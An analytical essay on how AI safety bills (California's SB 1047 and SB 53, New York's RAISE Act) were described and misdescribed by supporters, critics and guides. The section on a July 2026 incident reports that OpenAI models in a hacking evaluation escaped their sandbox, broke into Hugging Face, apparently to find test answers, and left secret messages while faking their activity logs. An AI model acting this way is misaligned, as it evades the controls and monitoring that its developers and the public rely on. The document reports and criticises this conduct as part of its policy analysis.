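Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, came out against the bill while it still had its June wording. She argued that the "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI because developers lose control of open models once they release them. Brookings otherwise listed opponents' errors in its article, but it found it "more ambiguous" whether Li had misrepresented the bill, and noted that the contrast between "a covered model" and the next line could have caused confusion. In August, legislators added the missing words about control.

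In his guide, Mowshowitz then called the claim that the shutdown requirement banned open source "pure misunderstanding or fabrication." He wrote that anyone who said open models could not comply was "either misinformed or lying." He was right about the August text, but he did not tell readers that the crucial words were new, and they were missing from both his list of recent changes and Calvin's. A reader could easily have concluded that Li and Andreessen Horowitz had invented the problem, when it had been real until legislators recently fixed it.

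The requirement to take reasonable care was probably a bigger obstacle for open models than the shutdown clause. Brookings reported that a determined person could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might decide that publishing a dangerous model was not reasonable care when its safeguards could be removed so easily. Wiener's statement that the bill did "nothing to stifle the power of open source model development" was therefore too strong.

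Mowshowitz reassured developers that they would be responsible for a harm only if their own lack of care had caused or materially enabled it, and only if the criminal could not have caused it another way. The second condition was his interpretation, since the bill's final text had no general rule about alternative means.

### Fine-tuning and the $100 million threshold

Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs." Brookings listed this claim among the misrepresentations, but it was partly true when the firm wrote it, because the fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost until August. Wiener repeatedly wrote in his letter that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train, although he mentioned large fine-tuning projects once.

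The firm then made the much broader claim that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way will be subject to the law." That was wrong. The bill counted slightly modified copies as derivatives, but its main duties fell on developers, which the June text defined as those who used enough computing power to pass one of the thresholds. A startup that adapted an open model with less computing power than that was not a developer.

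Some of the firm's other evidence was also weak. It counted three existing models, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and the largest Llama 3.1, as above 3 × 10^25 operations, but it was applying the threshold for fine-tuning to the models' initial training, for which the threshold was 10^26. It argued that early-stage startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that several had raised that much from investors, not that they had spent it on training. It also predicted that improving chips would bring many startups under the bill, but cheaper computing would have made it harder to reach a fixed cost of $100 million.

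Many people also believed that officials could lower the $100 million threshold. Mowshowitz wrote that someone had told him about an informal survey in which only about 25 percent of people were confident that this could not happen. He did not report how many people took part or how the question was worded, and some of the other 75 percent may not have known either way, so the figure is at best weak evidence that confusion was common. He was right that officials could not lower the threshold. The Assembly privacy committee had written in June that only future legislation could change it.

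The confusion was understandable, because officials could have changed other numbers. From 2027, the Frontier Model Division could have set new computing thresholds. Andreessen Horowitz was wrong to complain that there were "no requirements or guardrails" on this power. Any new definition had to reflect scientific evidence and accepted standards, and had to target the models most likely to enable critical harms.

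The Division might still have had reason to lower the fine-tuning threshold substantially. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much further training. It cited leaked figures suggesting OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. OpenAI said a model's behavior could begin to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 samples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or 65 million times fewer.

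Mowshowitz's guide applied the label "Moot or False" to the claim that the state could set the fine-tuning threshold arbitrarily low. The claim was certainly moot once the bill had a permanent $10 million floor. Until then, the Division would have needed evidence to lower the threshold, but the bill set no fixed minimum.

### Predictions that supporters called false

Supporters called both predictions and statements about the bill's text "false." Wiener's letter listed the prediction that the bill would undermine innovation and cause companies to leave California as a "false claim." In his guide, Mowshowitz called a similar claim about startups leaving "obvious nonsense."

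Part of this argument was about whether the bill could legally apply to companies outside California. Y Combinator had written that such companies would be free of the bill's burdens. Wiener replied that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the text did not require any connection to California, and thought this made the bill vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. A reader of Mowshowitz's guide asked what would give California authority over a Texas company with a Texas computing cluster, which the guide had not explained.

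The claim that startups would leave California was an uncertain forecast, and Mowshowitz treated it as one by offering to bet against anyone who believed it. He had good reason to doubt it, since the bill applied to almost none of them and a model cannot be open in Texas and closed in California. He acknowledged that startups might leave because they misunderstood the bill, and that large companies might have slightly less money to buy them.

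The critics' evidence did not prove much either. Andreessen Horowitz noted that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023 and that Apple, HP and Tesla had moved headquarters or built major facilities elsewhere, but all of this happened before SB 1047 existed. Apple and Meta offered a more relevant example. They had recently withheld AI products from the European Union because of its rules, which suggested that a company might withhold a model from California without moving away.

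In a letter urging Newsom to veto the bill, House Democrats mentioned that companies might leave California or withhold models. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, responded in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi called the prediction that companies would leave "entirely unsubstantiated by the history of Silicon Valley," which was fairer than calling it false, and quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, an expert on regional economies, who expected a small compliance burden to do no harm. Gandhi said little about companies withholding models.

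Gandhi had a stronger case against a factual claim in the same letter, that developers would have to follow NIST testing guidance that did not yet exist. The final bill required developers only to consider such guidance, and NIST had published some in July. But the letter and the August amendments seem to have appeared within days of each other, and Gandhi relied partly on the amended text, including its reasonable care standard and $10 million floor for fine-tuning.

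Mowshowitz also said it was false that the bill dealt with "imaginary" risks. He cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update appeared to cause more than $500 million in damage, to show that computer failures can reach that scale. But he accepted that someone could reasonably oppose the bill because they judged the risks too small or unlikely, a disagreement that the text of the bill could not settle.

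### The charge of lying

Mowshowitz sympathized with people who were confused, since many were reading legislation closely for the first time. He blamed a "deeply dishonest campaign," led by Andreessen Horowitz and Meta, to "knowingly spread false information." In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely likewise accused Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator of making things up.

Several of the claims were false, and the people making them had money at stake. According to the passage about Li that Alexander later quoted, she had founded a billion-dollar startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz and did not mention this in her *Fortune* article. Readers should have known about that connection, but it does not show that she disbelieved what she wrote, and the June text gave her some reason to believe it.

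The best evidence against Andreessen Horowitz is its August letter. A month after Wiener had corrected the firm, its chief lawyer cited the bill section by section and still told him that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law. A lawyer reading that closely should have noticed the definition of a developer. This was careless at best and may have been deliberately misleading. But the same letter conceded most of Wiener's point about perjury and identified a gap in the shutdown clause. The firm also rejected his description of its warnings as fearmongering.

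Y Combinator's claim about jail was false. Lovely reported that dozens of startup founders had signed the letter containing it, and many of them had probably trusted the organizers to describe the bill correctly. Mowshowitz did not identify any false statements by Meta in the guide.

Other errors look more like neglect. In a letter of opposition posted in August, the National Venture Capital Association, a trade group, attacked a requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability (NVCA, 2024). Legislators had replaced that wording on 5 June and removed the whole concept of a hazardous capability from the bill later that month. The group may have reused an old letter without checking it.

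The industry coalition's letter of 23 August objected that critical harms included "automated phishing campaigns." The claim sounded absurd but was defensible. Ordinary phishing would not have counted, but the final definition covered a model that acted with little human supervision and caused $500 million in property losses through conduct that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. A model that independently defrauded people on that scale could have met that definition.

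Supporters made the same kind of mistakes, but hardly anyone called them liars. The Transparency Coalition, which had backed the original bill, complained in Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog* that lobbyists had "de-fanged" it. The group wrote that the February version had required developers to ensure their models "could not create critical harm." Opponents had used the same exaggeration to attack the bill. Wiener had misdescribed when his bill allowed fines, and Brookings when the attorney general could sue.

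People on both sides misread the bill so often that an error alone is weak evidence of a lie. The evidence supports the narrower charge that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator alarmed founders with claims they could easily have checked. No public evidence, such as an internal message, shows that they knew the claims were false.

Many of the critics' remaining objections did not depend on a misreading. Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had written to Wiener on 7 August. After the amendments, she said in a statement that Chau quoted that the bill still lacked evidence, used arbitrary thresholds, and made developers liable for what others did with their models, and that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks. Chau in turn accused the sponsors of deception for advertising the "elimination" of a Division whose main functions survived. He also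 suspected Wiener of delaying easy concessions to win good publicity in August, but offered no more proof of that motive than Mowshowitz had offered of Meta's.

### The veto and Alexander's account

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, two days after Brookings had urged him to judge the bill by its actual text. He wrote that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

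Scott Alexander did not believe this was the real reason. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Our Side of the Story*, he pointed out that opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would never reach small models, and supporters had gladly given them. One of his sources suggested, more charitably, that Newsom wanted to regulate the uses of AI instead of the models. A company that fine-tuned a model for legal work, for example, would be responsible for the result. Alexander replied that this would not help if al-Qaeda fine-tuned a model for terrorism, because terrorists do not comply with California regulations.

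Alexander attributed the defeat mostly to personal influence. The investor Ron Conway had helped organize the technology industry against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom, had given $200,000 to fight it, and had apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Alexander also named the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan. He was surprised that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed the bill. He suggested that her reasons might be her friends and donors in technology, her own investments, or her hope that her daughter, rather than Wiener, would succeed her in Congress. He admitted that the last two explanations were conspiratorial. He did not show that a favor, a donation or an investment had changed anyone's decision.

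His evidence about public opinion was stronger. He accused opponents of publishing a poll with a heavily slanted question. People from both sides then agreed on a neutral wording, and when asked with that wording, Californians supported the bill by 62 percent to 25. Gandhi had cited another poll with 77 percent support. The level of support evidently depended on the question, but a clear majority supported the bill in these two polls.

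Alexander thought supporters had lost because their opponents had spent decades building political influence, while the AI safety movement was new to politics. He expected some supporters to look for allies on the left, which Ball had asked them not to do. Other supporters warned the industry that it had rejected the least strict bill it would ever get, but Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was less strict.

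## 2025 and 2026: annotated guides to SB 53 and the law in operation

SB 53 gave its opponents less to attack than SB 1047 had. Wiener introduced it in January 2025. On 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that he was expanding it to make the largest AI companies disclose how they manage risk. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that companies now complained mostly in Wiener's office, about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. The guides to SB 53 had fewer rumors to correct, which left more room to explain the bill's text.

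### What the signed law requires

Most of the law depends on its definition of "catastrophic risk." AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the signed text, which defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Thousands of unrelated email scams therefore could not add up to a catastrophe under SB 53, which settles for this law the question Quintin Pope raised about SB 1047.

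A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets danger thresholds, tests its models against them, reduces the risks, protects unreleased weights and manages the models it uses internally. Because each company sets its own standards, it could apparently meet the requirement on outside evaluators by saying that it seldom uses any. A cautious company also has a reason to promise little, since breaking its own framework is a violation.

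A smaller company's transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model covers only basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

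Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, and the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A company with little revenue that trains an equally large model still has to report on it, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

### How the guides presented it

SB53.info placed annotations beside the bill's clauses, and a companion FAQ answered common questions in plain language. Their creator supported the bill but kept the site neutral. Elsewhere, the creator argued that nobody yet knows which precautions make an advanced model safe, so the state should first find out what companies are doing. Airlines must write and follow safety plans, and the creator saw no reason to expect less of AI companies.

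The FAQ addressed several fears left over from SB 1047, explaining that SB 53 created no new agency, did not require a kill switch and did not make companies liable for what their models do. This was true of both the draft and the signed law. Transformer added, however, that a published safety policy could later help a judge or jury decide what counts as reasonable care, so the law might strengthen lawsuits without creating a new right to sue.

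The Center for AI Safety's newsletter correctly explained that SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on safety risks, while older California law protects any employee who reports a violation. But it said that "frontier developers" must publish a framework, although only large ones must, and it dated the bill's passage to 17 September, although LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records the Senate's final vote, 29–8, on 13 September.

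The newsletter's explanation of incident reports had a more important problem. It said governments need to hear about incidents so they can intervene before these "escalate into catastrophic outcomes." That is a good reason to require reports, but the bill required very few before anyone had been hurt.

### How the FAQ went out of date

The FAQ described a draft from the summer of 2025. Legislators then changed most of the numbers in it, and several of the rules.

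| Subject | Draft the FAQ described | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue test for a large developer | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Duties of smaller developers of frontier models | None | A short transparency report, incident reports and whistleblower rules |
| Highest fine | $10 million, for repeated knowing violations that caused catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
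| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| New whistleblower protections | Included contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers | Only employees responsible for safety risks |
| Where incident reports go | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services |
| Who can update the definition of a large developer | Attorney general, within limits | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

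The FAQ was accurate when written, but someone who relied on it after September would have overestimated how strict the law was toward big companies and wrongly believed that it placed no duties on startups. Few startups could afford to train a model above 10^26 operations anyway. The FAQ cited an estimate that such a training run cost about $70 million in mid-2024.

The California Assembly's privacy committee listed two other late changes that turned out to matter. Legislators limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm, and they removed the risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures. Jason Winshell of the San Francisco Public Press reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

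Some of the draft's figures kept appearing after the law was signed. The United States Studies Centre's account of the signed law still listed fines of up to $10 million. It also incorrectly described companies' incident reports as open to the public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state publishes only an anonymized summary each year.

### The audit clause

Under the draft, an independent auditor would have checked every year whether a large developer was following its own safety policy, and whether the policy was clear enough to determine compliance. The Assembly privacy committee had added this requirement and delayed it until 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

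Some people who liked the bill thought this was much too late. One commenter on the FAQ called the bill almost good, but wanted audits by 2026 or 2027 and feared that AI might cause a disaster before 2030. The commenter also worried that legislators elsewhere would see that an audit requirement was already law and not bother to pass an earlier one. Another concern was that companies would choose lenient auditors.

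SB53.info agreed that the industry did not need so long, because large accounting firms could hire the technical experts they lacked. Auditors who were negligent or misrepresented their findings would face fines, although SB53.info said the $10,000 maximum was probably too low. It said there was no obvious reason why a California law would discourage other states from acting sooner.

Legislators then deleted the clause. Transformer wrote that enforcement was now more "trust" than "verify," because catching a company that broke its own policy would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. The deletion also weakened the creator's comparison with airlines, which rested partly on the independent audits airlines undergo.

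Illinois later passed a similar law that does include an audit requirement. This doesn't show that the commenter's fear was wrong, because by then California had no 2030 requirement that could have made Illinois complacent.

California has since approached audits less directly. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one new law that creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors and another that requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend whether independent verification should become mandatory.

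### Chilson's three objections

Neil Chilson published *More on SB 53* in his newsletter, *Out of Control*, while the legislature was finishing the bill. He thought the bill would do more harm than good but called it "certainly" less onerous than SB 1047. His post raised three problems and proposed fixes for most of them, which made it more useful to a legislator than much of the criticism in 2024.

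His first objection was about changes made by third parties. A developer must publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of its model, and Chilson asked what would happen if someone else modified it. The original developer might not know about the change, especially if the model had open weights. He proposed adding a sentence saying that such changes created no new duties.

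The signed law does not include that sentence, but its wording mostly addresses his point. A developer must produce a report when "deploying" the modified version, which means making it available to someone else. If a stranger fine-tunes a downloaded model and releases the result, the stranger has deployed it. The incident rule is less clear because it covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, which could include an altered copy. But the 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. The FAQ had already noted that the draft did not punish developers for failing to report what they could not have known.

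Chilson also assured readers that companies fine-tuning someone else's model had no obligations. A reader asked why the computing power from the original training would not count toward the fine-tuner's total, since the bill's total includes it. Chilson had the better reading, because a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, and the fine-tuner did not carry out the original training.

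His reading does leave a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 5 × 10^25. The total of 1.3 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 operations itself, so the model might have no frontier developer. A similar gap remained in SB 1047 for models that started below the threshold.

Chilson's second objection was that employees could abuse the whistleblower rules. A worker facing dismissal could claim retaliation and get a court order by showing "reasonable cause," and the company could not suspend that order while it appealed. Chilson called this a "layoff shield." He also expected lawyers to use the required quarterly reports to officers and directors as evidence that a board had known about a problem.

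He warned readers that he was not a labor lawyer, but he described the procedure correctly. One of his proposed fixes was to require some link between the report and the dismissal. The law already requires one, because the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the whistleblower section, for instance by punishing someone for making a protected report. The FAQ called the remedies standard for whistleblower laws. California's Labor Code did already allow injunctions on the same showing of reasonable cause for employees who reported legal violations, and kept them in force during appeals.

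Chilson still had a point about layoffs. The law lets a company dismiss a protected employee for unrelated "conduct," which may not cover a job lost to budget cuts. The law also does not specify how the quarterly reports affect the confidentiality of lawyers' advice. But the rules protect only a small group of employees. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell reported the opposite complaint, that late amendments had left too few people protected and weakened the safeguards.

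The law's text confirms Chilson's third objection, that the thresholds were inconsistent. A model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it," he wrote. The inconsistency is larger than he suggested, because small developers face no fines. The legislature nearly conceded the point in the law's findings, which state that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and may require more legislation. The FAQ defended the revenue test as a way to spare companies that could not afford to comply, which is a reason to accept the inconsistency but does not remove it.

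Chilson was less persuasive about large companies outside the AI industry. He noted that the revenue test counts all of a company's income, and that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million. Almost none of them train frontier models, and he agreed that nearly all would license one whether or not SB 53 passed.

### Dean Ball's position in 2025

Ball, who had written in 2024 that SB 1047 would strangle AI, was much milder about SB 53. He did not think it addressed what most Americans worried about, but said "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing." He told Transformer he was about 75 percent confident it would become law by the end of September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

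Ball's views had changed less than the legislation had. SB 53 consisted largely of transparency rules and whistleblower protections, two parts of SB 1047 that he had wanted legislators to consider separately. He later joined the advisory group for Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice. By the time it appeared in November 2026, he was working at OpenAI, one of the companies most affected by SB 53.

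### The OpenAI hack and the reporting rule

The law faced its first serious test in July 2026. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service connecting their test environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently looking for the answers to the hacking test.

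OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

The definition of a critical safety incident explains most of this. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. Another category requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The Hugging Face attack did not come close to meeting any of these conditions. The whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition that also includes weight theft that damages property. An employee could therefore have legal protection for reporting a theft that the company had no duty to report.

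The case is less clear under the remaining category, which requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk." Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reported that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which sounds much like deceiving the developer's monitors.

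The law's exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior," meaning the deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The exception is therefore narrower than KQED suggested when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state could still have decided that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk. But its official testified on 10 August, before METR published its findings late that month, so the answer should not be taken as a judgment on the faked logs. The office later told Mission Local that the law does not require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

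Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. This is plausible because the bill's reporting rule included models acting autonomously in ways that increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet. The bill would also have required outside audits. But it applied only to models above its computing and cost thresholds, so his claim also depends on how OpenAI trained the models involved.

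OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that, a month after the attack, the company asked California to strengthen the law. One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

### Compliance and enforcement so far

The public record of SB 53's first year is thin, partly because legislators gave the Office of Emergency Services until 1 January 2027 to publish its first summary of incident reports, and gave the attorney general the same deadline for whistleblower reports. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

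The evidence on costs is also weak. Chilson called compliance programs of this size expensive but gave no figure. The FAQ argued that the extra cost should be minimal for a company that already complied with the similar bills then proposed in New York and Michigan. SB53.info's creator argued elsewhere that the safety policies and model cards of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already met most of the requirements. Both arguments are reasonable for the documents, but neither measures the staff time that incident reports, internal-risk summaries and whistleblower procedures take.

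California's best-known enforcement action against an AI developer seems to rest on laws other than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and asks the court to end a public nuisance. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

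Neither news account mentions SB 53. The complaint could still cite it in support, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and lets the state base claims on violations of other statutes. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, which resembles the misleading statements about catastrophic risk that SB 53 bans. But that ban covers only risks large enough to meet the law's definition of catastrophic, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

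The older laws also offer Bonta more remedies. SB 53 lets him seek only fines, of up to $1 million per violation. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he is seeking a smaller penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but he can also ask the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits. Around the start of December, he and a state senator introduced another bill to slow the development of AI and manage its risks, CBS News reported in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

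### Frontier models below the threshold

Defenders of all three bills had argued that computing power was the best available proxy for what a model could do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026). This cast doubt on the choice of 10^26 as the bills' threshold.

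SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by receiving rewards for good answers, can take a lot of computing power. A company that used 6 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that Anthropic's figure also includes the later stages, so a difference in counting can't explain why these models fell below the threshold.

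Under SB 53, a model below the compute threshold is not a frontier model, even if it is one of the best in the world. Anthropic would have no legal duty to publish a transparency report when releasing such a model or to apply its framework to it. The law only "encouraged" companies to report incidents involving these models. Anthropic published safety information about its models before SB 53, so the public may not have lost much. But a less forthcoming company with equally efficient methods could publish nothing.

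Anthropic itself can still be covered. Kaplan wrote that *most* of the models were below the threshold, and a commenter on backslashN's post guessed that Anthropic's strongest ones were above it. One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. The whistleblower rules would then protect its safety staff even when they reported dangers from a smaller model, because their chapter refers to "foundation models" of any size. A company that had never used 10^26 operations on a model would have no duties under SB 53, however high its revenue.

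Another gap concerns models trained on the output of other models. A company could train a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keep it for internal use, and have it produce training data for a smaller model that needs only 3 × 10^25. The text does not mention computing power spent on producing training data. If that doesn't count toward the smaller model's total, the company would have to give the state confidential summaries about the large model but would not have to publish a report on the one it released.

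Computing power is still a useful measure despite Kaplan's figures. He still called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and among models trained by similar methods in the same year, the one trained with more computing power will probably be more capable. But a fixed number becomes outdated as methods improve. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take only 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026.

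The performance clause that Wiener removed from SB 1047 in June 2024 would probably have covered such models. Mowshowitz wanted to keep it on the grounds that a capable model is dangerous however little it cost to train. Kaplan's figures support that reasoning, but they do not settle which performance tests should count.

Other measures have problems too. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies pace their work partly by "pretraining loss," which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss would reflect better methods, which a count of operations misses. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, which SB 53's count includes and which trains models to write code and solve scientific problems.

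California cannot adjust the threshold quickly, because under the signed law the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change it. The draft described in the FAQ would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether outsiders can check which models the law covers, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

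## June 2025 to 2026: the readings of New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. Only one state senator voted against it, and a narrow majority of Assembly Republicans joined the Democrats in voting for it. Later that month, Mowshowitz went through the bill clause by clause in *RTFB*. He told readers it was short enough to be "a breeze" to read, called it "centrally a transparency bill" and strongly supported it.

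The right text was harder to find because the bill was amended during the session. According to Open States, which tracks legislation, the Assembly printed one amended version on 16 May and another on 9 June. Mowshowitz dismissed as nonsense the claim that legislators had rushed the bill, since it had been public for months and New York bills do not normally get a public hearing. That was fair for the bill as a whole, but the last amendments, which removed two of its main requirements, were printed three days before the legislature voted.

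### Which models and companies the bill covered

The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), put duties only on "large developers," companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training such models. A model normally counted as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power.

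A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the guide noticed that a model had to meet both the cost and operations thresholds, so one trained for $99 million would not be covered however many operations it used. Mowshowitz had disliked SB 1047's cost test for much the same reason, but he did not raise the problem in this guide. He thought only one existing model, xAI's Grok 3, had probably passed 10^26 operations. He also praised the definition of cost as clear and generous, but did not mention that it counted only the final training run, which was one reason it was generous.

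The second way to qualify was through distillation, in which a developer runs a large model on many questions and trains a small model to produce similar answers. The small model is much cheaper to run and can keep much of the large one's ability. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini as an example, and noted that OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling ChatGPT.

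Without a rule on distillation, a company could train an expensive model, keep it private and release a small copy that fell below the threshold. The June text therefore counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the larger model was one, the two had "similar or equivalent capabilities," and the distillation used more than $5 million of computing power.

Mowshowitz asked o3-pro, an OpenAI model, how many distilled models would qualify. Its estimate was probably none yet. It projected that by 2029 about six American companies would be training frontier models from scratch, and about six more, starting with Cohere, would pass the $5 million threshold by distilling them.

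Those six extra companies might not have had any duties. A company that made only distilled models, at $6 million each, would have needed 17 of them to spend more than $100 million. Mowshowitz stated the $100 million rule correctly in his next paragraph but did not apply it to the forecast. In practice, the distillation rule would mainly have covered smaller models from companies that were already large developers.

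One LessWrong reader could not find the $5 million condition in the bill and worried that, without it, the bill might cover a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialized models and then let an intern distill one of Meta's largest models for a few hundred dollars. Another commenter explained that the current version was A6453B and that the legislature's download link still opened an earlier one. A third commenter had quoted a rule about safety plans before training, then found that it also came from the earlier version.

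Mowshowitz used the correct version of the bill. The earlier version would not have covered the hedge fund either, because the New York State Senate's March draft already required a large developer to have trained a frontier model costing more than $5 million. The fund's specialized models were not frontier models, and its distilled model cost almost nothing. The June amendments moved the $5 million minimum from the definition of a developer to the definition of a model. This helped the large developers, whose cheapest distilled models no longer counted as frontier models.

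The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 57* oversimplified the definition by describing the bill as covering any model costing at least $100 million in computing power. This left out the 10^26 test and the distilled models.

### Critical harm and the ban on dangerous deployment

A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that both acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would, if a person did it, be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

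Mowshowitz quoted this definition and then misread it. In his summary, a harm could qualify if it involved one of these weapons, *or* an autonomous act, *or* a crime. If a gang directed a model step by step through a billion-dollar theft, his summary would include the theft because it is a crime, but the bill would not, because humans were in charge throughout. The same condition excluded human-directed cyberattacks on power grids, which SB 1047 had covered.

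When another person caused the harm, the bill attributed it to the developer only if three further conditions were met. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor, the person's conduct had to be a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the harm had to be one that better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced. Mowshowitz read the definition to mean that any developer who triggered it had "screwed up." His reading fits these conditions well, but they did not apply when a model acted alone.

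He made the bill sound narrower than it was when he explained "deploying" as giving a third party access. The June text also counted a developer's own use of a model, except for training, development, evaluation or legal compliance. A company that kept a model private but used it to run its customer service would have deployed it, and would have had to publish a safety and security protocol first.

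This mistake affected his reading of the bill's strictest clause. In the New York State Senate's June text, that clause barred large developers from deploying any frontier model if doing so posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Mowshowitz treated this as common sense, but the ban covered dangerous internal use as well as public releases. Transformer said the clause applied when a company's own tests found such a risk, and MultiState said it applied when the developer determined that there was one. The text contained neither limit, so a developer with clean test results could still have broken the law if a court found the risk unreasonable.

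Another clause, which required "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk, is missing from Mowshowitz's list of what a developer had to do before deployment. The two clauses regulated companies' conduct as well as what they published. Most of the RAISE Act concerned documents, so calling it a transparency bill was defensible, but the label drew attention away from the clauses that companies had most reason to fight.

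### Incident reports and fines

Large developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Any actual critical harm was a safety incident. So was a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorized use, but only if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm."

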